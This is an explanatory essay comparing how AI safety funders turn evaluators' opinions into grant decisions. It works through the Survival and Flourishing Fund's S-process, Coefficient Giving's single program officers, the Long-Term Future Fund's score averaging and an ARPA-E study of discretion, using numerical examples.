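# Committees and single program officers in AI safety grantmaking

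## How several opinions become one funding decision

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Philanthropists fund a good part of it, and much of their money comes from a few wealthy donors. Hundreds of applicants ask for funding each year, from students who want a few months' stipend to policy institutes with a full staff. The evaluators who assess these applications often disagree, so a funder needs a rule for turning their opinions into a yes or a no. Three funders in the field have used different rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each of several evaluators direct part of the money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, puts one specialist in charge of each grant. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged the votes of a small team.

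### Why donors delegate

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and young projects, received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to a former chair's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. A donor who spent an hour on each of those 878 applications would need 22 full working weeks, and many applications need more than an hour. ACX Grants, a programme attached to the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. The organiser explained in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that some good ideas went unfunded because the programme could not examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

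Besides taking time to read, applications are hard to judge because applicants know far more about their projects than donors do and have every reason to oversell them. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post for a grantmaking platform of that name, adds that information about applicants is scattered across the internet and that it is often hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. Because Habryka was offering a remedy for a fee, his claim that the vast majority of philanthropists fail at this deserves some discount. More usefully, he estimates that a donor who wants to pick projects directly should set aside about 50 hours per round. A donor who only wants to decide which evaluators to trust needs about 10, and one who brings along a trusted evaluator needs two or three. These donors save time by assessing a few people instead of hundreds of projects.

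Funding for AI safety may grow quickly. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His figure is a modelled projection for all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had done so. If AI safety received 1% of the projected money, it would get $400 million a year, more than forty times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in the year to March 2023.

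More evaluators would help, though perhaps less than one would think. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure doubted that evaluator hours are the main bottleneck in giving away billions well. The manager wanted more of the ability to notice important considerations that others underrate and to act on them. If that is right, it matters a great deal what a funder does when one evaluator sees something the others don't.

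### Projects, people and processes

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) by Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the two people signing off on Open Philanthropy's grants. He distinguished three kinds of delegation, using a grant for research into new malaria treatments as his example.

In project-based delegation, the donor delegates only the search for grants. A program officer is a staff member who specialises in one field, investigates possible grants there and recommends them to senior staff. If the officer hears of a malaria research project, they have to convince the donor or the board that it will work. In people-based delegation, the donor also delegates the judgment, so once the officer is convinced, the donor agrees without knowing the details. In process-based delegation, the donor sets criteria and a procedure, then invites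 proposals and assembles a review board. Each reviewer rates each proposal on several criteria, and the donor combines the ratings using a formula fixed in advance. The US National Institutes of Health often work this way.

Karnofsky thought each of these approaches had its own typical problems. In project-based giving, the person who knows least about the field makes the decision, so officers recommend the grants they can easily justify over the ones they think best. People-based giving depends entirely on choosing the right people, which Karnofsky considered very hard to do without working alongside them for a long time. It also allows favouritism, and a donor who defers to generally impressive people will tend to fund fields that are already popular. Process-based giving is slow and rigid, and applicants learn to write for the criteria. The more judgments it combines, the less an unusual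 one can influence the decision.

He preferred people-based delegation because Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. He made an exception for processes that experts design specifically to find hits. All of this rests on his impressions of Open Philanthropy and other funders, not on data, and he was describing the approach his own organisation had already chosen. He also warned that the categories are simplified and that many funders mix them, as the three funders here do.

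### Who decides at each funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", combines the judgments of several evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. In 2025, twelve recommenders recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Tallinn specified how much to defer to each recommender and could make final adjustments to the amounts. For 2026, the fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million.

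Coefficient Giving is a much larger grantmaker that works in many fields besides AI. By Habryka's account, it has arranged over a billion dollars of grants for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz alone. One investigator looks into each potential grant and writes up the case for it. The investigator's manager and senior leadership must then approve the grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, although certain senior staff control small pools of money that they can grant without the standard approval.

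The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and pooled money from many donors, and part-time fund managers decided which grants to make. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, describes a procedure in which one manager investigated and scored each application, others could add scores, and the application succeeded if the average score passed a threshold. The managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. A successor with a different team, the Transformative AI Fund, is taking applications.

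### Three rules applied to the same projects

The three arrangements simplify to three decision rules. With a single officer, a project gets money if the officer thinks it is good enough. Under the averaging rule, it gets money if the evaluators' mean score passes a threshold. Under the champion rule, it gets money if at least one evaluator with money to direct wants it enough, whatever the others think.

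Suppose three evaluators score three projects from −5 (actively harmful) to +5 (excellent), and the funding threshold is 2.5. The scores are made up, but the Long-Term Future Fund used this scale and, for part of 2022 and 2023, this threshold.

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | −4 | 1.3 |

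Under the averaging rule only A gets money.

For the champion rule, suppose each project costs $100,000 and each evaluator has $100,000 to spend on a favourite. Evaluator 1 picks B, evaluator 2 picks C and evaluator 3 picks A, so all three projects get funded.

With a single officer, what gets funded depends on who the officer is. If each evaluator applied the same bar of 2.5 to their own scores, evaluator 1 would fund A, B and C, evaluator 2 would fund A and C, and evaluator 3 would fund only A.

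Any of these rules can also include a veto. If every evaluator may block a project they consider harmful, evaluator 3 blocks C. A and B remain eligible because nobody scored them below zero.

Averaging and championing gave different results partly because the champions spent $300,000 and the averaging committee spent $100,000. If the committee also had $300,000, and there were a fourth project, D, with scores of 3, 2 and 2, the committee would lower its bar and fund A (3.0), D (2.3) and B (2.0), but still not C. The champions would still fund A, B and C, because D is nobody's favourite. The committee prefers a project that everyone mildly likes to one that two people love and one person thinks harmful, and the champions do the reverse.

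The mean also hides the reason for a low score. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 would give the same 1.3 that C received, but two evaluators want C badly and the third thinks it would do damage. A donor would presumably want to know about that disagreement before saying no. B has a different problem. Evaluator 1 has already given it the highest possible score and cannot express stronger support. On a committee of three, a single +5 carries a project over the bar only if the other two scores add up to more than 2.5.

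The result also depends on who votes. If only evaluators 1 and 3 had scored B, its mean would have been 3.0 and it would have passed. If evaluator 3 had not scored C, it would have passed easily with a mean of 4.0. This matters for any committee where some members score only some of the applications, as at the Long-Term Future Fund.

The champion rule can leave even A, the project everyone agrees on, without funding. Only evaluator 3 ranks A first, so if evaluator 3 had preferred another project, A would have received nothing despite scoring 3 from everyone. The others have little reason to step in, because each would rather let someone else pay for A and keep their own budget for a personal favourite. Lightcone Commons, whose platform runs on a version of the S-process, describes the same problem among donors, saying that everyone in nonprofit funding wants to be the last to give. It splits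 a project's cost among the funders who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also reduces the problem by asking recommenders for marginal value curves (statements of how much good each further dollar to a project would do) instead of a single favourite.

A funder should worry more about champions if it fears funding harmful projects more than missing good ones. Suppose a project is harmful and each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a great one. A single officer would fund it 10% of the time. If any one evaluator can approve a grant, the chance rises to 27% with three evaluators and 72% with twelve. The same probabilities apply to an excellent but strange project if each evaluator has a 10% chance of seeing its merit, and in that case having more evaluators helps. Real evaluators talk to each other and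 share assumptions, so their errors are not independent and the true differences would be smaller. Still, a rule that lets one person approve a grant funds more odd successes and more bad ideas. Vetoes restore some of the protection against bad ideas, but they also let one mistaken sceptic block a good project. Lightcone Commons decided against vetoes, so funders and evaluators there cannot block each other's grants.

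None of the three funders applies its rule in pure form. A program officer at Coefficient Giving usually needs approval from above, which amounts to a veto. If evaluator 2 were the officer and evaluator 3 the approver, C would probably fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds some averaging. Its 2025 round included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator built from the average of all the recommenders' inputs, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million. Championing still decided some cases. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, received a $200,000 recommendation from the Freedom Track, a panel of three recommenders with a special interest in preventing concentrations of power, and nothing from the other two panels or the synthetic mean.

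### Four standards for comparing them

Whether any of this works well in practice is a separate matter from the arithmetic, and it takes standards that an outsider could check.

Diversity of judgment here refers to whose dissent can change an outcome. Counting evaluators measures this less well than changing one evaluator's opinion, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the funding decision changes. In the example, evaluator 2 can block A under the averaging rule by lowering a score from 3 to 1, which brings the mean down to 2.3, but evaluator 1 can do nothing more for B. Under the champion rule, evaluator 1 can get B funded without the others' support, and nobody can stop a project merely by disliking it. With a single officer, the other two evaluators can't change the decision.

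Accountability depends on whether an outsider can name the person behind a grant and question them. Nine of the twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round agreed to publish their names, and the fund breaks down its recommendations by panel. An outsider can therefore trace AI Safety Camp's $200,000 to three people, one of them anonymous, but not to a single person. An average of several opinions is even harder to question, because no single person holds the resulting view. Even so, the manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure called its track record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and gave that as the main reason for not handing the fund's name to a new team.

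Depth is the number of hours and the amount of information that go into each decision. Elapsed time is a bad proxy for depth, since an application can sit unopened in a queue for months. Hours are also an incomplete measure, because an evaluator who has worked in a field for ten years knows things that a newcomer could not pick up in a week of reading.

Applicants' experience depends on how long they wait, how much work an application takes and what feedback they get. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months, though it cites no source and has an interest in making its rivals look slow. Karnofsky made a related complaint that process-based funders find it hard to have honest conversations with applicants about their chances. A single officer can tell an applicant early on that the answer will probably be no, while a fund manager with one vote among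 several can only guess at the outcome.

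## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: each evaluator directs part of the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first S-process round, in late 2019, distributed about $2 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The second round of 2021 distributed $9.6 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was a recommender in that round and later described it in detail. His account and the fund's announcements explain most of the procedure.

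### From applications to grants

Tallinn first invites people he thinks would make good recommenders. In 2021 he chose the final six with some randomness and a few rules of thumb, such as wanting varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders. The six reviewed the list of applicants, declared their conflicts of interest and voted on those conflicts. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund the applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from decisions on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. He also thought recusals mattered less than one would expect, because another recommender could still fund the project.

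For each application, a recommender entered three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount of funding at which another dollar would do no good, and how much the curve between those points bends. If the curve is straight, and a project's first dollar is worth 10 and its value reaches zero at $400,000, another dollar is worth 5 once the project has $200,000. A recommender who doubled the value of every first dollar would get the same result, because the software only compares that person's values with each other. The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

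The recommenders then met four times, for hours at a time. The software highlighted disagreements, and the group voted on which ones to discuss. They kept revising their curves during and between meetings, and could see roughly where the money would go if they stopped there. Their inputs locked near the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn also enters curves, for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let a given person direct the first dollar and how quickly that value falls as the person directs more. In 2021 the recommender with the largest budget directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest. Since these budgets could change, recommenders had to rank more projects than they expected to fund.

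Finally, the software allocates the money in turns, one recommender at a time (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each recommender's turn allocated $1,000. The money goes to the project where it is worth most according to that recommender's curves, given what every project has already received from anyone.

Tallinn can adjust the resulting amounts and make grants that were not recommended through the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The round's recommendation was $223,000.

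### An example with two recommenders

Suppose recommender R1 has $300,000 and R2 has $100,000. To keep the example short, each turn allocates $100,000, and all the curves are straight lines. R1's curve for project P starts at 10 and falls to zero at $400,000, and R1's curve for project Q starts at 6 and falls to zero at $300,000. R2 thinks P is worthless, and R2's curve for Q starts at 8 and falls to zero at $200,000. R1 goes first.

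| Turn | Recommender | Value of P | Value of Q | Money goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R1 | 10 | 6 | P |
| 2 | R2 | 0 | 8 | Q |
| 3 | R1 | 7.5 | 4 | P |
| 4 | R1 | 5 | 4 | P |

P receives $300,000 and Q receives $100,000. If the software had averaged the two curves for each project and allocated the whole $400,000 by those averages, the first $100,000 would have gone to Q (7 against 5), the second to P (5 against 4), the third to Q (4 against 3.75) and the fourth to P (3.75 against 1). Each project would have received $200,000.

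R2's contribution to Q effectively went to P, a project R2 considers worthless. Without R2, R1 would have put $200,000 into P and its last $100,000 into Q, which R1 by then valued at 6, compared with 5 for P. Because R2 had already funded Q, R1 spent that $100,000 on P instead, so Q got $100,000 either way. If R2 could have waited until R1 had finished, Q would have received $200,000.

Large turns exaggerate this. With $1,000 turns, P gets about $267,000 and Q about $133,000, and R2's participation adds $56,000 to Q and $44,000 to P. But recommenders still have an incentive to let someone else pay first. Mowshowitz saw this in 2021, when several recommenders would often agree that an organisation deserved money, and whoever funded it had less left for their other priorities. He believed that everyone tried to enter honest values anyway, and the process seems to depend quite heavily on their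 doing so.

### The 2025 round

In 2025 the fund had six recommenders on its Main Track and three on each of two specialised panels, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The Fairness Track looks for ways AI could empower disadvantaged people. The fund had expected each specialised panel to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million and the Freedom Track $13.99 million, 41% of the total. Tallinn's curves determine how much each recommender can spend, so he presumably found the Freedom Track's judgment more convincing, or the projects it favoured more in need of money.

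The Survival and Flourishing Fund published 88 recommendations from the round. Thirty of them had support from only one track and received nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Seventeen came from the Freedom Track, ten from the Main Track and three from the Fairness Track. The thirty totaled $4.52 million, about 13% of the money. The fund does not break the figures down by person, so some of these projects may have had several supporters within their track.

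| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $754,000 |
| Ovelle Bio | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

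The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got nearly all of its recommendation from the Freedom Track. A few champions may have backed a project that others didn't want, but the result isn't clear evidence of that. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track, and if the 2021 conflict rule still applied, he could not have funded MIRI. Also, $1.392 million of the total was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising the same amount from other donors, and the software gave applicants a boost for accepting such pledges. A year earlier, the Freedom Track had recommended only $54,000 for MIRI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), even though Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were on the panel both times.

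By contrast, almost three quarters of the money for FAR AI, a research organisation, came from the mean. Its recommendation also includes a $719,000 matching pledge that pays 25 cents for each dollar raised elsewhere, so FAR AI would have to raise $2.876 million to collect all of it.

Of the 88 recommendations, 57 included nothing from the mean, but an averaging committee might still have funded some of them. The mean directed only about a tenth of the money and shared the round with twelve real recommenders, so a project could get nothing from it because they had already funded that project well. In the example above, suppose a synthetic mean with its own $100,000 were added after R1 and R2 had finished. The average value of P would have fallen to 1.25 and that of Q to 4, so P would get nothing from the mean, although averaging from the start would have given P $200,000. To find out what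 a real averaging committee would have done in 2025, the fund would have to rerun the allocation with the whole budget following the average curves.

Projects that nobody champions sometimes still get funded through the mean. In 2024, Pour Demain, The Future Society and History Lab received a combined $194,000 from the synthetic mean and nothing from any of the three tracks.

### Thin investigation and rewards for asking

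Mowshowitz's main complaint about the 2021 round was how little time the recommenders had. Besides the meetings, he spent many hours reading applications, doing research and talking to applicants, and he still felt this was far too little for $9.6 million. The group investigated only some of the organisations, usually with one person doing the work and not spending very many hours on it. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with, in his words, "remarkably little backing those decisions up".

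By Mowshowitz's account, the recommenders relied on reputation when they lacked time. An applicant did better if a recommender knew them, or knew someone trustworthy who did, and earlier funders' decisions influenced later ones. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Mowshowitz is a critic of that movement, which may have coloured this part of his account. But he had taken part in the process himself and praised the other recommenders, and people in that position would probably rely on what they already knew.

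Mowshowitz also noticed that applicants gained by asking for more. Suppose a recommender values an organisation's first dollar at 10 and stops funding when the next dollar is worth 5. If the organisation could use at most $200,000, a straight-line curve gives it $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its best ideas are the same. Recommenders could correct for this by bending the curve, but he felt that choosing a curve to produce a particular grant was a hack, and he thought people's corrections were far too small.

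This was partly because there was so much money in 2021 that any recommender, given the entire budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mostly needed to seem better than nothing to at least one recommender. With less money, recommenders would have to compare good projects with each other, so enthusiasm would matter more and a plausible budget would matter less.

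Mowshowitz suggested hiring people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started, and to look more closely at those likely to receive large grants. This would address the recommenders' lack of time without changing who decides. In its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still asks recommenders only to skim each eligible application, citing their limited time.

### When one enthusiast is wrong

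The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person may be mistaken. Mowshowitz thought the S-process was an extreme case. The formula hardly distinguished between a project that the other five recommenders found unimpressive and one that they found harmful, so a single enthusiast could fund either.

In practice, recommenders could argue against each other's choices. Some initially wanted to fund several organisations that colleagues considered harmful, and many of those organisations ended up with nothing. Tallinn could also cut the budget of any recommender who behaved recklessly and decline to invite them again. Mowshowitz mentions an "ultimatum" that recommenders could have used in an extreme case, though nobody did and he was unsure whether it would have worked.

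Mowshowitz thought that people and institutions are generally too quick to stop others from acting, which is another reason to accept the curse, besides the better chance it gives unusual projects. But the persuasion that restrains reckless recommenders can also discourage bold ones. By his account, a vague sentence of doubt about an applicant's competence could do real damage, and recommenders favored projects with concrete, conventional results. In practice, the S-process was therefore more cautious than its algorithm alone would make it.

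Under the original rules in 2021, any recommender could object to a grant and keep it off the public list, although the organisation would still get the money. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to do this to one organisation, and to two others if they had been funded, because people would otherwise have taken his silence for approval. The recommenders voted unanimously to drop the rule, so that the fund could publish the grants without implying that each recommender agreed with all of them.

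The fund now marks a recommendation with an asterisk when a recommender wants to disown it publicly. In 2025 Zig Zag Technology had one asterisk on its $30,000, and Ovelle Bio had two on its $667,000, meaning that at least two recommenders objected. Ovelle Bio still received $108,000 from the synthetic mean. If curves still cannot go below zero, as seems to have been true in 2021, a grant that a recommender considers harmful counts the same in the average as one they consider worthless, so averaging is a poor safeguard. Mowshowitz had proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see.

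Some of the fund's caution comes from its board, which can narrow the choice of grants however freely the algorithm lets recommenders spend. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, argued in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that the small board running the fund had been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants to allow. He went on to launch an alternative.

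### What applicants go through

A round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. It also planned three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million to give away. Individual researchers can apply only if they have a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money for them.

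Speculation Grants can give organisations money before a funding round makes its recommendations. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses trusted people, called speculators, who can each approve grants on their own at any time of year. Most organisations have the money within a month of approval. The grant counts towards whatever the round later recommends, and if the round recommends less, the organisation keeps the larger sum. The Secure AI Project, for instance, had already been granted $520,000 when the 2025 round recommended $383,000.

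A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. They can add applications without one but rarely do, and over 95% of those they evaluated in past rounds had one. So almost every successful applicant first has to convince one speculator, which makes the process much more restrictive than a panel of twelve suggests. However, the speculator only has to like the project enough to make a grant that may be as small as $10,000.

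Applicants may never learn who judged them. Six of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous in 2024, and three did in 2025. Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect colleagues who want anonymity, but the fund does not require them to publish. The recommenders also change from round to round, so an organisation that reapplies after a rejection or seeks to renew a grant can expect some new readers.

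### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026 and lets many donors share one group of evaluators. It builds on software used to distribute more than $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The round's grants have since been decided.

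In the most important change to the method, evaluators share costs in proportion to their budgets, as the platform's donors do. According to *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder. If one evaluator wants to give a shared project more than the other does, that evaluator pays the rest alone.

Under this rule, still in steps of $100,000, R1 pays three quarters of the first $100,000 for Q because R1 has three times R2's budget. R2 pays the remaining $25,000 and spends its other $75,000 on Q, so Q gets $175,000, compared with $100,000 under turn-taking. R1 has $225,000 left for P. R2 could still get Q up to $200,000 by staying out of the round and donating afterwards, but this would gain Q $25,000 rather than the $100,000 it would gain under turn-taking.

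Habryka also dropped the Speculation Grant requirement, the specialised tracks, the compulsory meetings and the boost for matching pledges. Evaluators can stick to fields they know and need not look at every application. He estimates that they will need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each later round. They earn 2% of the money they direct, or $400,000 between them if a round distributes $20 million. Paying evaluators should give them some of the time that Mowshowitz found lacking. But because the fee depends on how much money they direct, they also have a reason to recommend what donors already like and no financial reason to advise a donor against giving.

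Applicants do not need to be charities. They fill in four sections, which they can edit after submission. Habryka planned quarterly rounds, with answers about two months after each deadline. A commenter on the launch post objected that someone who applied just after a deadline would wait five months. Habryka replied that after the first round, waits would average closer to two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds. The platform lets donors give individuals a budget for immediate grants, much like Speculation Grants. He aims for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks.

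## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: a program officer leads each grant

A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving is usually a program officer or a junior colleague on the same team. Investigators have time to get to know each applicant, while S-process recommenders do not. The investigator leads the grant but normally needs a senior colleague's agreement twice before Coefficient Giving pays out any money.

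### From first conversation to payment

A grant usually goes through five stages, although teams vary them. In the "strong interest" stage, the investigator talks to a potential grantee, usually one the team found itself, and sends a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague for agreement. Coefficient Giving wants this agreement early to avoid asking people with little chance of a grant for detailed information. Teams often skip this stage for renewals and for people who applied through an open call.

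The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the grantee plans to do, what might go wrong and how they would use grants of different sizes. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019), adapted from internal guidance for program officers, describes grantees who had never considered what they would do with twice the money they asked for. Thinking about it often led to a much better grant. Levine was often concerned that applicants asked for too little, whereas Mowshowitz worried that S-process applicants gained by inflating their budgets.

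For conditional approval, the investigator sends a fuller write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who discuss it and decide, often within one or two weeks. According to Levine, the write-up includes the best argument that the grant will achieve nothing and explains why the investigator doesn't find it decisive. Investigators are also supposed to make checkable predictions, which staff use when a grantee seeks renewal.

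An outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, formally approves each grant and carries out legal checks. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have received funding, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. In 2024 the median payment took 22 days for individuals and most US nonprofits, and 76 days for universities outside the US. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. The investigator checks in with them, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal.

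The 99.5% figure means that conditional approval effectively decides whether a grant is made. It doesn't show how often leadership turns an investigator down. That rate would be a better measure of the officer's power, but Coefficient Giving's description of the process doesn't include it.

### The 50/40/10 rule

Open Philanthropy once set numerical limits on how far it would defer to a program officer. In March 2017, Helen Toner added a "50/40/10 rule" to her account of the process in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. If an officer recommends $10 million of grants, at least $5 million must go to grants that senior staff understand and support. Up to $4 million can go to grants that haven't persuaded senior staff, but that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to $1 million can go to grants that meet neither test, subject to basic checks that they don't create risks for Open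 Philanthropy.

Because the rule covers a whole portfolio, it accommodates small unusual projects more easily than large ones. A $1.5 million grant that senior staff find baffling doesn't fit. The officer can give the project $1 million instead, or explain it well enough that senior staff can at least imagine being convinced. If the officer has already spent the $4 million allowed for grants of that second kind, the officer has to convince them fully.

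Karnofsky described the rule as an experiment. He and Cari Tuna, who signed off on grants with him, wanted to follow enough of each officer's work to know whether to keep trusting that officer with the rest. When they questioned a grant, they were mostly checking the officer's judgment and did not expect to understand the grant completely.

Whether the rule still applies is unclear. In its current account of its process, Coefficient Giving doesn't mention the percentages, only small pools that certain senior staff control, which sound narrower than a tenth of every officer's portfolio. The technical AI safety team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a research training programme that places fellows with the team. A tenth of that would be more than $15 million, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund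 granted in the year to March 2023.

### Why so few people decide

Toner argued that a funder can make more sophisticated decisions if fewer people have to understand each one. An officer who knows a field well can support work that has no track record and no evidence a newcomer would recognise. The hope was that, as trust grew, senior staff would need to check only a claim or two. Otherwise, officers put forward the grants they can easily justify, which is the problem Karnofsky saw in project-based giving.

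If an excellent but hard-to-explain project has a 60% chance of convincing each approver, and every approver must agree, it has a 60% chance of being funded with one approver, 36% with two and 13% with four. An officer who knows this will probably stop proposing such projects. But more approvers also make a bad project with a persuasive officer behind it less likely to be funded, so having few approvers only helps if the officers are good.

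An officer can also improve a project before anyone votes on it. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025), who had joined Coefficient's technical AI safety team about a year earlier, describes how a researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged Gross to be more ambitious and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on proving software correct, and have said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. A committee would have scored the original request as a $10,000 experiment. But Mendel was recruiting colleagues when he told this story, and Theorem's later success with investors isn't evidence that it has made AI safer.

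### What happened at ARPA-E

Some better evidence comes from outside AI safety. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studies ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Its program directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each director designs a funding program and recommends which proposals to accept, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The directors also collect scores and comments from outside experts but can ignore them, so their choices can be compared with those of a hypothetical committee that funded the highest-scoring proposals.

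The study covered 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5, and the directors selected 31% of the proposals. In each programme, the imaginary committee would have funded as many proposals as the director did, choosing those with the highest mean scores. Goldstein and Kearney called a funded proposal "promoted" if the committee would not have funded it.

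Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted, meaning they would not have been funded if projects had been chosen by average reviewer score. If the directors had chosen independently of the scores, about 69% would have been promoted, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent.

The directors also tended to favour proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer. In a comparison within programmes that accounted for both the highest and lowest scores, each extra point on the highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of funding, while the lowest score made no significant difference. Decisions by a single director therefore somewhat resembled those made under the champion rule. Among proposals with the same mean score, directors also favoured those that reviewers called "creative", though only 2% of reviews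 used the word.

Goldstein and Kearney found no significant difference in publications, patent applications or signs of commercial progress between the promoted projects, which scored below the mean-score cutoff, and the projects above it. The estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for patent applications runs from promoted projects being roughly 20 percentage points less likely to have one to 25 points more likely. Projects that would have failed a cutoff based on their lowest score were 14 points less likely to have a patent application, so the harshest reviewers may have identified real weaknesses.

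The study can't show that the directors chose better than a committee would have, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. Even the oldest projects had only about six years to produce results, and transforming the energy system would take decades. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

For Coefficient Giving, I would take the first half of the result more seriously than the second.

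Discretion clearly changed which projects got money, but the evidence that it did no harm is much weaker. ARPA-E's directors also had outside reviews when they chose projects, whereas Coefficient Giving's process has no standard stage for collecting them.

### The committee of 2019 to 2022

Open Philanthropy has itself tried averaging votes. In 2019 it stopped relying on a single program officer to set the size of grants to some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including AI safety organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. Members could also vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the final amounts.

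Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. Staff found it hard to decide how large each grant should be, and they didn't understand the organisations well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding came from Open Philanthropy. They hoped that involving more people would make the judgments less idiosyncratic and give each organisation more "points of accountability". Open Philanthropy also admitted that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. Donors who treat a large funder's grant as evidence of vetting may therefore be relying on less scrutiny than they assume.

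The committee avoided majority and consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment, and averaging budgets leaves more room for it than averaging scores. Suppose three members divide $9 million, and one wants to give an organisation $6 million while the others want to give it nothing. The average is $2 million. The organisation would get the same amount if each member had $3 million to spend and its one supporter gave it two thirds of that. Averaging budgets is therefore equivalent to giving each member an equal share of the money, so the committee's method is more like the S-process than a vote with a pass mark. The main difference is that the S-process software adjusts each person's spending to what the others have already funded.

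The committee's 2019 grant to MIRI was for $2,112,500 over two years when MIRI announced it. Open Philanthropy added money that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). In 2020 the committee set a two-year grant of $7,703,750, of which $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) reported that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

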